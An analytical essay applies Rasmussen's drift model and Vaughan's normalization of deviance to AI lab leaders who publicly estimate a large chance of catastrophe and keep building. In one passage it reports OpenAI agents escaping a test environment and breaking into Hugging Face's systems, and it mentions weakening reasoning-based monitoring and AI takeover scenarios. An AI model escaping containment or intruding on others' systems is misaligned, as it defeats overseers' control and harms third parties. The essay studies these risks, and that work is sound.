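# Openly stated risk acceptance by AI lab leaders as a challenge to drift models

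## How drift models explain accidents that nobody chose

Drift models explain how an organization can move toward an accident through many small adjustments, each of which seems sensible to the people who make it. Nobody decides to accept the danger, because nobody sees it. Some leaders of frontier AI companies (the firms that build the most capable AI systems) say publicly that their work may contribute to a catastrophe, at odds such as 10 to 25 percent, and they keep building. This seems quite different from drift, so it isn't obvious that one theory can cover both.

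### Rasmussen's migration model

The best-known drift model comes from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who studied industrial risk for decades at Risø National Laboratory. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he began by criticizing accident investigations. Workers practically never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by working to rule. Investigators can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule after any accident, and accident reviews often name human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80 percent of cases. But the rule-breaker was usually following established practice, and Rasmussen wanted to know what had shaped that practice.

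His answer starts from the freedom people have in how they do a job. A crew can load a ship in many different orders, at different speeds, and with more or fewer checks. He treats each way of doing the work as a point in a space enclosed by three boundaries. Past the boundary of economic failure, the work costs more than the organization can bear. Past the boundary of unacceptable workload, it demands more than people can or will give. Past the boundary of acceptable performance, it is no longer safe.

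Inside the space, conditions change from day to day, and workers change their methods to suit. Rasmussen likens this local variation to Brownian movement, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Two gradients (steady pressures that make moves in one direction easier or better rewarded) give the variation an overall direction. Workers discover which methods take less effort, which pushes work away from the workload boundary, and managers reward methods that cost less, which pushes it away from economic failure. Both gradients push work toward the boundary of acceptable performance. Small changes toward that boundary tend to save somebody time or money, so they are more likely to last than changes away from it. Rasmussen expects a "systematic migration" toward the boundary as a result, and if an organization crosses it at a point where it can't step back, an accident may follow.

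Rasmussen calls safety campaigns a counter gradient to the cost and effort gradients. He thinks they help preserve the safety margin, the distance between normal work and the boundary. But those gradients persist, so a campaign works only while people keep it going.

Rasmussen later applied the model to hospitals with the physician Richard Cook. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) argued that the true position of the boundary is uncertain, and that only accidents give unambiguous information about it. In the meantime, an organization has its own working limit somewhere inside the true one, which they call the marginal boundary. People sometimes cross the working limit on purpose. Usually nothing happens, and after enough uneventful crossings the limit moves outward. A painful and well-publicized accident tends to move it back in, and a long quiet period lets it move out again.

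In one of their examples, a surgical team had to cancel an operation with the patient already under anesthesia. The patient would need an intensive care bed afterwards, but the expected bed didn't become free because the person in it got worse. The team hadn't been reckless by the hospital's standards. Staff there had got used to starting operations expecting a bed to become free, and normally one did.

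The model is mainly illustrative. Its axes have no units, and Cook and Rasmussen noted that there was little or no work on locating an organization's operating point (its current position in the space) or tracking how that point moves. This makes the model much easier to apply after an accident than before one.

### The ferry at Zeebrugge

On 6 March 1987 the passenger and vehicle ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, flooded and capsized. The British government's page on the case, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, gives the death toll as 193. Rasmussen drew a causal tree of the accident that goes much further back than the failure to shut the doors.

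One part of the tree concerns the ship's stability. A shipyard had added equipment that made the ship heavier, truck companies' routines led to excess loads, and passenger management allowed too many people aboard. Another part concerns docking. Operations managers had transferred the *Herald* to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, so the docking procedure changed. Standing orders and time pressure from the same managers shaped how captains planned and how crews worked, and the crews came to rely on unsafe rules of thumb. In Rasmussen's reading, all of these people were trying to be cost-effective in their own part of the business, at different times and in different departments. An analyst can fairly easily see how these decisions combined after the capsizing, but at the time, he writes, the decision makers "very likely will not see the wood for the trees."

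Rasmussen describes a problem that is harder to fix than a failure to collect the facts and pass them on within the company. The number of passengers the ship could safely carry depended on how heavy the trucks were, what the shipyard had added to the ship and how the crew left the berth. A passenger manager could not have found the safe limit by studying passenger numbers alone, because other people's decisions kept changing it. *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen and Svedung, 2000) concludes from a set of accident cases that the decisions leading to an accident are usually sound by local criteria, that the activities behind them often have no working connection with each other, and that only the accident reveals the pattern linking them.

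Protective measures can make this worse. Designers of hazardous systems rely on defence in depth, meaning several independent barriers, any one of which should stop an accident. Suppose, for illustration, that there are three barriers and each fails one time in a hundred. All three then fail together one time in a million. If one barrier lapses entirely, because maintaining it was expensive and it never seemed to do anything, the chance of disaster rises a hundredfold, to one in ten thousand, but nothing looks different on an ordinary day. The people who dropped the barrier have saved money and seen no harm, and those in charge of the other two still assume they have backup. Rasmussen expects such defences to degenerate systematically under steady cost pressure, and he notes that investigators often conclude that an accident had been waiting for its release.

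He goes further and argues that if an extra precaution had removed the "root cause", another cause would very likely have triggered the accident at another time. This is plausible for a company in the state the *Herald*'s operator was in, but it is hard to test because nobody can rerun the voyage with the doors shut and see whether an accident later happens.

### Making the boundary visible

If accidents come from migration toward a boundary that people can't see, telling workers to be careful or punishing the last person in the chain will do little to prevent them. Rasmussen also doubts that widening the safety margin alone will help much, because people adapt to the extra room and use it up. He cites research on anti-lock car brakes, where changes in driving offset the safety that the brakes were meant to add. A redesign can even do harm if it makes the final loss of control more abrupt.

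His preferred remedy is to identify the boundaries of safe operation explicitly, make them visible to the people who work near them, and give those people a chance to learn to cope there. He thinks operating close to a known boundary may be safer than relying on a large margin that erodes unpredictably under pressure. Rasmussen and Svedung keep this remedy and also recommend counteracting the pressures.

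The remedy depends on whether someone can find the boundary. Rasmussen thought engineers could do so for tightly structured systems such as nuclear and chemical plants, where predictive risk analysis can specify the conditions for safe operation. For less tightly structured work, he called it an open research problem. He also separated hazards by how much experience can teach about them. Factories learn about common injuries from statistics, and airlines learn from the latest crash, but where a single accident would be intolerable, designers need reliable models of how one would unfold before any has happened. If a technology had neither an accident record nor such models, there would be little information about the boundary to display.

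### Drift into failure and the normalization of deviance

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker took up Rasmussen's idea under the name "drift into failure", a slow, incremental movement of operations toward the edge of their safety envelope. The central case in his paper *Why we need new accident models* is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after a screw-and-nut assembly in the tail wore out and failed. In the 1960s the manufacturer had recommended greasing the assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval had grown to 700 hours by 1985, 1,000 by 1987, 1,200 by 1991 and 1,600 by 1994. In 1996 the task moved to a schedule of once every eight months, which for this airline meant about 2,550 hours. The interval between checks for wear also grew, from 2,500 hours to about 9,550. Dekker stresses that each extension went only a little beyond the existing norm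 and that the regulator agreed to the changes in the wear checks. He traces the drift to lopsided feedback, because an airline can see at once what it saves by servicing a plane less often but can hardly measure how much safety it has given up. Each safe landing then seems to confirm that the last extension was safe.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a related process in NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. She called it the normalization of deviance. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) defines the term as a process in which people gradually come to regard a breach of safety norms as normal because they keep committing it and no disaster follows. In an interview for Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalls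 that she expected to find amoral, calculating managers but found an agency that had consistently followed its own decision procedure. She says NASA had come to treat a known flaw in the booster rockets' rubber seals as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept coming back.

Barkett and colleagues think the same process is under way at AI companies. They name four mechanisms behind it: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, organizational structures that keep safety information from the people who could act on it, and regulators who grow too close to the industry they oversee. They write that normalization of deviance "does not require villains." They chose their historical cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure. The same caution applies to Rasmussen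 and Dekker, because investigators rarely study organizations that drifted for years but stopped in time or were lucky.

### What the models assume

Drift models assume that nobody decided to accept the accident at any step. They also assume that people judged each step by the information and rewards they had in their own position, and that nobody in any of those positions could see where the boundary of acceptable performance lay or how close the organization had come to it.

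These cases support the claim that nobody chose the accident, but not the stronger claim that nobody knew of a risk. The surgical team knew that it had no bed, and NASA's engineers had observed and documented damage to the seals for years. In a passage of Vaughan's book that appears in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, engineers and managers together arrive at a view of the situation that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong" while they kept getting evidence to the contrary. At the last wear check on the Alaska Airlines plane, in 1997, mechanics measured the play in the assembly at exactly the allowable limit, and the rules didn't make clear what to do about that. Six days later, after another, more favorable measurement, the airline put the plane back into service with the old parts.

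Drift theorists allow that people may know they are taking risks. Dekker says only that people often do not see the drift. Even when they notice that a safety constraint has loosened, he adds, they may judge the possible loss to be small compared with the immediate gain. Rasmussen goes further, observing that commercial success in a competitive environment involves working at the edges of accepted practice, which necessarily carries a risk of crossing the limits of safety.

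An executive who says that AI may cause a catastrophe therefore disproves the stronger claim, at least for that executive's company, but not the weaker one. A person can believe that disaster lies ahead without knowing which decision will cause it, or whose. Still, drift models don't fit this case well. NASA's managers thought the seal problem was an acceptable risk, and the airline thought the plane was fit to fly. Neither told the public that the chance of disaster was one in ten or higher. The cost and effort gradients can explain how people stop noticing a danger, but not why anyone would announce one of that size and carry on.

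## What AI executives have said about catastrophe, and what their numbers mean

Some AI executives warned about the technology before they had AI products to sell. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes two early warnings. In 2014 Elon Musk, who later founded the AI company xAI, said "We are summoning the demon." In February 2015 Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

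A person's own estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe is usually called their p(doom). Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a very loose estimate in a 2011 interview on the web forum LessWrong. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a 2025 column, reported figures for Amodei and Musk, and Axios' *Amodei on AI* reported Amodei's answer when an interviewer asked for his p(doom) on stage that September.

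In 2026 the warnings became longer. Another Axios *Behind the Curtain* column quotes Amodei's 38-page January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. In September OpenAI's chief scientist published *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), and Amodei followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*.

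| Speaker and role | Date | Figure or wording | Event | Reason for going on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | 2011 | Perhaps 5 percent, perhaps 50 | Human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI | None in this answer | LessWrong interview |
| Sam Altman, later head of OpenAI | February 2015 | "probably the greatest threat" | The end of humanity | Did not yet run an AI company | Platformer |
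| Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | May 2023 | A "global priority" | Extinction | None in the statement | Platformer |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | 2025 | Up to 20 percent | AI destroying humanity | "Most likely it'll be good"; if not, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen" (July) | Axios |
| Sundar Pichai, head of Google | 2025 | Underlying risk "actually pretty high" | AI destroying humanity | Expects humanity to rally as the risk rises | Axios |
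| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | September 2025 | 25 percent | The future of AI going "really, really badly" | 75 percent chance that it goes "really, really well" | Axios |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Casualties "potentially in the millions or more" | A major biological attack, among other dangers | Thinks people can get through if leaders are candid | Axios |
| Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI | September 2026 | "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer | People losing control of the future | Defence against other AI; staying at the frontier | Pachocki |
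| Amodei | September 2026 | Possible in 6 to 12 months | A swarm of AI agents taking over the internet | Medical and economic benefits; keeping AI out of authoritarian hands | Amodei |
| Altman and Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | November 2026 | No figure | People losing control of the future | "imperative to continue building smarter AI" | OpenAI |

Only three people in the table gave a number, and Legg's is fifteen years old. The idea that AI leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent therefore rests mainly on estimates from Amodei and Musk. The others describe the danger without giving numbers, sometimes in very strong words.

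### Why they say they keep building

Amodei gives his reasons most fully. In his November essay he calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. In his more personal September essay, he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago.

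Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to protect people from other AI, including AI that criminals control and AI that pursues its own objectives. This is a little circular, since each company's progress adds to the dangers that the others cite as a reason to hurry. Pachocki seems aware of this. He writes that OpenAI steers its research toward self-improving AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but stresses that he isn't recommending a great acceleration to the research community as a whole. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

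In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders gave two reasons in *Governance of superintelligence* for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) despite the risks. The first was that it would lead to a much better world. The second was that stopping its creation would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", a reason that readers on the Effective Altruism Forum highlighted in *Governance of superintelligence by OpenAI*.

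By November 2026 Altman and Brockman were presenting human control as both the reason to build AI and the reason to limit it. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), Altman told the New York Times that he and Brockman both think handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", but that they differ on the risks and the safeguards.

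Unlike the others, Musk's remark is closer to resignation than to an argument. In July 2025, after releasing a new model, he said that he expected AI to turn out well and had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't.

Other executives dismiss the worry or once did. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, compared AI to a microwave oven in a New Yorker profile that November. Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust and that any estimate of its probability is a wild guess, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. He has since changed his position, and Irreplaceable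 Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes him on the need to make sure that superintelligence "serves rather than endangers us".

### What the figures refer to

Amodei's 25 percent, the best-known figure, is his estimate of the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", though people often take it for a probability of extinction. The interviewer had asked for his p(doom), which Axios explained as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei said he hated the term and answered a broader question. His answer would cover extinction, but it could also cover a biological attack that kills millions, or a dictatorship that AI makes impossible to overthrow. He gave the other 75 percent to a good future, which leaves no room for anything in between, so he was probably giving a rough split between bad and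 good.

Retellings further change which event an estimate refers to. In its earlier column, Axios described Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent as the chance that AI "wipes away our species", but in 2026 it applied the same range to "a catastrophic outcome". It noted in the later article that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Two people who both say 20 percent may therefore disagree widely about how likely humanity is to survive.

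Few speakers give a time span either, and this matters. If the danger is the same every year, a 20 percent chance of catastrophe over ten years is about 2.2 percent a year, but over a century it is about 0.2 percent a year. The higher rate would seem to call for an emergency response, while the lower one leaves decades to find a solution. Musk's figure, as reported, fits either. Legg did give a period, though it starts at an unknown date. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a clearer one in September 2026, when he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported. When Amodei warned about a swarm of agents, he gave a period of 6 to 12 months but no probability. He was also describing a much smaller event, a persistent network of hijacked computers that might do hundreds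 of billions of dollars in damage, with worse to follow if AI kept getting more powerful without better safeguards.

It's also unclear how the speakers assume people will respond to the risk. Pichai said he was optimistic even though the underlying risk was high, because he expected people to rally against the threat as it grew. He seems to distinguish the risk if people carry on as they are from the lower risk once they have reacted. His optimism depends on people noticing the danger in time and agreeing on what to do about it, and as head of Google he is one of the people who would have to act. Amodei objects to treating the risk as fixed. He thinks it's a mistake to imagine AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice", because developers' choices change the odds, and he believes the right choices can make the risks very small. On this view, the 25 percent estimate is partly a forecast of how well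 developers, including Amodei, will behave.

Most of the figures are also estimates of the total risk from all developers, not of the risk the speaker's own company adds. Amodei claims that AI has a one in four chance of going very badly and that Anthropic makes this less likely, and these beliefs are consistent. Someone who hears only the first will think he is confessing to something much worse than he is. He might still be wrong that Anthropic reduces the risk, and a p(doom) figure can't settle whether it does.

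These figures are personal estimates, not measured failure rates. Axios asked its readers whether they would board a plane at such odds, but the comparison is misleading. Airline crash rates come from counts of flights and crashes, and no such counts exist for civilizations that built superintelligence. The estimates also differ too widely to come from a shared measurement. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, puts p(doom) at 10 to 20 percent, while the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99 percent. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such a probability is making "a wild guess".

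Even a guess can be worth taking seriously. If Musk's 20 percent were ten times too high, the chance of AI destroying humanity would still be 2 percent, which is enormous for such an outcome. The figures are also evidence of what the speakers believe, since a person who honestly says 20 percent doesn't regard the disaster as far-fetched. But they don't help anyone locate the boundary of acceptable performance.

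### Whether the warnings are marketing

Many critics suspect that AI executives talk about doom to promote their products. A product that might end the world must be very powerful, so investors may want a share of it. If the critics are right, the warnings should come from the executives with the most AI to sell, at times when their companies need money, customers or recruits. The warnings should also make the product look impressive and avoid admissions that could hurt the company in court or with the public.

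The recent timing looks suspicious. In October 2026, between Amodei's two essays on slowing down, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. According to Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026), the company's filing presented the share offering as a step toward reducing the dangers of AI. Trading began on 19 November, and eleven days later Reuters covered the second essay in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on that news, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026), which cites Reuters. Many things can move a share price in one morning, but investors clearly didn't abandon the stock.

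The summer's events could explain the timing equally well. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Amodei says this incident and AI's growing role in building its successors changed his mind about the pace of development. An executive might have published a warning in September whether sincerely alarmed in July or preparing to sell shares in November.

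The older statements are harder to explain as advertising. Musk and Altman gave their early warnings before OpenAI existed, and Legg gave his estimate when DeepMind was a year old and had nothing to sell. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, years before Anthropic was founded. This doesn't rule out self-interest. In a 2015 remark that the plaintiffs quote, Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime. When OpenAI launched as a nonprofit that December, a reputation for taking the danger seriously could help it attract donors and researchers.

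The talk of doom became quieter as the money grew, though, which is awkward for the claim that it was marketing. In late 2023 Altman said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on the coming age of AI didn't mention extinction. A month later Amodei published a long essay about how well things could go, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". If fear were their best sales pitch, they had little reason to drop it then. Both men may well have changed their emphasis to suit investors and regulators, but the change made them sound more reassuring.

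The warnings also don't make the companies' products look very good. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's main method for checking on its models, reading the reasoning they write out as they work, is becoming less reliable. He also thinks that progress in alignment, meaning getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards, may not keep up with progress in intelligence. Amodei admits that Anthropic has had incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe. If a critic counts even these admissions as clever marketing because they make the speaker more credible, then anything an executive says about danger would confirm the theory that the warnings are marketing, and the theory would no longer predict anything.

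Anthropic's share filing is weaker evidence than it looks, for either side. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". By Ortutay's count, 93 of the filing's 335 pages cover risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600. But the law requires companies to disclose risks, and lawyers have good reason to list too many, since it is harder for investors to sue over a risk they knew about. The filing shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought the subject belonged there, but not how likely anyone at Anthropic thinks extinction is.

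The warnings also have downsides. In 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house and then threatened to kill everyone at OpenAI's headquarters. Platformer, whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, argued that much of the public's fear of AI comes from what its builders have been saying for a decade. Some people in the industry think the fear is bad for business. In a memo to staff that Platformer reported, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and predicted that OpenAI's "positive message" would win. Her job is to sell AI, so she presumably has a view on what sells it. Huang and Nadella, who have had as much AI business to promote as anyone, made reassuring statements instead.

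OpenAI's lobbying doesn't fit well with a related suspicion, that companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that would burden smaller rivals. A company with that aim would have lobbied for the rules, but Platformer reports that OpenAI lobbied against a California bill to set safety standards for frontier developers and pressed the European Union to weaken its AI Act. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, sees a long-standing habit among technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. This is a serious charge, but it is one of hypocrisy rather than regulatory capture.

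Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, objects instead that he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI can't build superintelligence. He calls the idea of AI improving itself a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with the technical problems. His objection could be right even if every executive were sincere, but it has become harder to defend since he wrote it. By the end of November AI had solved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The proof doesn't show that AI will escape human control, but it makes it less plausible that the systems are many key innovations away from outperforming people at difficult research.

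Marketing probably affects when and how loudly executives talk about catastrophe, but it doesn't explain very well why several of them believed in the danger to begin with.

### The executives' words in court

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, such as computer systems. The plaintiffs also say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms. The companies didn't immediately respond to requests for comment.

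Much of the complaint's introduction consists of the leaders' own warnings. The plaintiffs quote Altman's statements from 2015, Amodei's 25 percent estimate, Musk on "civilization destruction" and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They also cite a recent amendment to Anthropic's share filing, in which the company told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Unlike critics who call the warnings exaggerated marketing, the plaintiffs treat them as accurate ("Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong") and argue that companies that know of such dangers should not continue.

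The complaint is advocacy, and it makes the record sound more uniform than it is. The plaintiffs write that the companies assign "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including the death of every human being. Yet of the quotations the complaint then lists, only Amodei's contains a number, and that number isn't the probability that everyone dies.

The suit does show that such talk carries legal risk. Altman couldn't have foreseen it in 2015, so it is little evidence of why he spoke then. But he and Amodei both published new warnings eighteen days after the plaintiffs filed, when they had good reason to expect that opposing lawyers would read them. If they had only been advertising, they would probably have been more careful.

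### Awareness and motive

The public record is good evidence that AI executives are aware of the risk of catastrophe. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a sentence about extinction from AI, so none of them could plausibly claim after a disaster that the possibility had never occurred to him. But they acknowledged a risk from AI as a whole over an unspecified period, and an executive could sincerely believe in that risk while judging each particular model safe enough to release.

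The record is much weaker evidence of motive. Amodei's reasons include the good that AI could do, which sounds like conviction, and the danger of letting authoritarian states get there first, which sounds like competition. In January he also described humanity as entering a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", which is closer to ideology. He may believe all of this, but so might someone who was building AI for money or status and needed respectable reasons. In the same essay he warned that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilization will struggle to restrain it at all, and he runs one of the companies competing for it. He has promised to stop if safe AI proved impossible, as a person acting on conviction should. But the promise is easy to make while he believes safe AI is possible, and outsiders could only learn whether he meant it if the evidence turned against him when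 he had a lot to lose by stopping.

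## Whether the migration model has room for a leader who knows the risk

The case against using drift models for AI companies rests on a short argument:

1. A drift model explains an organization's path toward an accident only if the people in charge don't see the risk or don't choose it.
2. Some leaders of AI companies see a risk of catastrophe.
3. They choose to keep building.
4. Therefore drift models don't explain what their companies are doing.

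The conclusion doesn't follow, because "the risk" doesn't mean quite the same thing throughout the argument. At Zeebrugge it was the risk that one ship would capsize on one crossing, whereas Amodei's 25 percent is the chance that AI as a whole goes very badly at some point, through anybody's actions. The argument is also wrong about Rasmussen's model, which doesn't require leaders to be unaware of the risk.

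### What Rasmussen asked about decision-makers

In his 1997 paper, Rasmussen lists what an analyst should find out about everyone who helps control a hazard, from legislators to operators. Most of the list concerns whether these people are able to control it: their objectives, their knowledge of the system's current state, and their competence. Under the heading "Commitment", he asks two questions about whether they will act properly. The first is whether their priorities are right, for instance whether management would pay to maintain the defences. The second is whether they are aware of the safety constraints, or whether nothing in their daily work prompts them to think about risk.

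He asks about priorities separately from awareness, which he would have had no reason to do if migration happened only to people who didn't know the risk. He wanted analysts to look for cases that include an executive who is aware of the danger but has the wrong priorities. He links such priorities to time horizons, which differ between markets, careers, financial forecasts and protection against major accidents. An executive may know that an accident is likely within thirty years and still have to answer for this quarter's results.

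The cost gradient also normally comes from managers, whom competition pushes to concentrate on short-term finances and survival. In shipping, he traced the pressure to levels above management. After the market slumped in the 1980s, competition neutralized the insurers and national authorities that should have acted as a check. Shipowners influenced the classification societies, which set and check technical standards for ships, and the two together failed to inform legislators adequately. The shipowners presumably had some idea that they were weakening a check on themselves.

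So drift in Rasmussen's own model does not require the risk to be unseen or unchosen. A critic could better argue that the model allows for an executive who knows the risk but does not explain that executive's choices. The model takes the cost gradient as an input and predicts how that pressure will affect the work, but it does not explain why someone who expects a possible catastrophe would apply the pressure. This argument seems right, and it limits what drift can explain about AI companies.

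### Vaughan and the amoral calculator

The usual alternative to drift is the amoral calculator, a decision-maker who weighs the advantages and disadvantages of breaking a safety norm and knowingly breaks it. Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) describes how this became the accepted explanation of the *Challenger* disaster. Congress had underfunded the shuttle, which therefore depended on fees from satellite companies. More flights meant more income, so managers supposedly ignored their engineers and broke the rules on reporting safety concerns.

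Vaughan checked this story against more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents and reconstructed the decisions about the booster rockets from 1977 to the launch. She found that the actions a presidential commission had called rule violations had followed NASA's rules. When a booster came back damaged, engineers first treated the damage as an increased risk. After analyzing it and finding what looked like a local cause, they reclassified the risk as acceptable, which loosened the standard for the next anomaly. On the night before the launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the cold weather by telephone. They had the data linking cold to booster damage, but none of them had drawn the chart that would have made the link obvious. Two of the commission's investigators, neither of them an engineer, drew it after the disaster.

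The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan had put culture in the place of power. The objection has some force. During the call, the contractor's administrators left the line, overruled their own engineers and came back with a recommendation to fly, which they could do because they were in charge. But Vaughan gives power a larger role than the objection suggests. She writes that NASA's top officials, Congress and the White House set up the tragedy years earlier, through political bargains that made routine and economical space flight a priority. She does deny that any of them meant to do harm or knowingly violated a norm.

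NASA's leaders sold the shuttle to Congress as a "space bus" and seem to have believed in it. An executive who tells the public that AI could kill millions of people isn't making the same mistake. Perrow's concern with who holds power and what they want is therefore more useful for understanding a chief executive, although Vaughan's account may still be better for understanding a team of testers several levels down.

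AI executives don't fit the amoral calculator very well either. The amoral calculator breaks norms, and the AI industry has few settled ones. In Vaughan's account, calculation becomes amoral when self-interest, economics or politics taints it and leads to intentional wrongdoing or harm. Amodei's published reasons are about curing diseases and keeping AI away from dictators. If he means them, he has weighed the risk and gone ahead out of conviction. People debating *Challenger* had little reason to consider this possibility, because nobody at NASA had announced a large chance of disaster and defended taking it.

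Vaughan's evidence against the amoral calculator also has limits. She cites the criminologist Peter Grabosky, who found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two of 17 case studies of misconduct by public bodies. But she grants that social context "can and does produce amoral calculation", and she discusses people who knew more than NASA's managers did. Executives who fixed prices in the American heavy electrical equipment industry knew they were breaking the law but didn't think of themselves as deviant, because everyone in the industry did it. She suspects something similar at Ford, where officials valued a human life at $200,000, found that fixing a flaw in the Pinto would cost far more than the expected accidents, and kept making the car.

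If Vaughan is right about the price-fixers, people can know the worst fact about a practice and still find the practice normal. Likewise, in a company where many colleagues hold similar p(doom) estimates, a one in five chance of catastrophe may come to feel like an ordinary part of the job.

The French safety researcher René Amalberti describes drift as a migration of practice past the official rules into a zone of violations that managers know about and tolerate. Hospital managers in another case from Cook and Rasmussen were in a similar position, although they broke no rule. A large American hospital was so full that one patient had to stay in the recovery room because no intensive care bed was free. The bed that patient needed was occupied by someone waiting for a place on a ward, and that place was occupied by a man waiting for a relative to take him home. Senior managers knew all about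 the shortage, joined in moment-to-moment decisions about beds and created a new nursing post to allocate them, but the hospital stayed full for about five weeks.

These managers knew that the work had little slack, but they presumably also thought it was safe enough. A manager who believed that a shortcut had a one in four chance of ending in disaster would probably stop it. Amalberti's tolerated violations therefore show that drift can occur under managers who know the slack is small, but not that it can occur under a leader who puts the odds of disaster as high as Amodei does.

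### Whether awareness stops the process

To support their claim that AI companies are normalizing deviance, Barkett and colleagues point to competition between the companies, and between the United States and China. This competition makes safety work look like friction, so people who urge caution have to prove their case while people who urge speed don't. Companies take good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety, which makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next, more capable model. Safety researchers may document a problem but lack the authority to stop a launch. The companies also write and enforce their own safety frameworks, the policies that set out what safeguards each dangerous capability calls for. Barkett and colleagues compare this to the Boeing 737 MAX, for which Boeing's employees did much of the certification work that the regulator was supposed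 to oversee.

They acknowledge that this evidence is also consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions, and they suggest checking whether policy revisions follow new safety information or rivals' moves. They also concede that people in AI safety are far more aware of the risks than their counterparts at NASA, Boeing or the American nuclear regulator were at a comparable stage. Some of the companies creating the risks are also among the most prominent in warning about them. They answer that awareness doesn't prevent normalization if the organizational structures that cause it stay in place, although they admit this is "easier to assert than to verify empirically."

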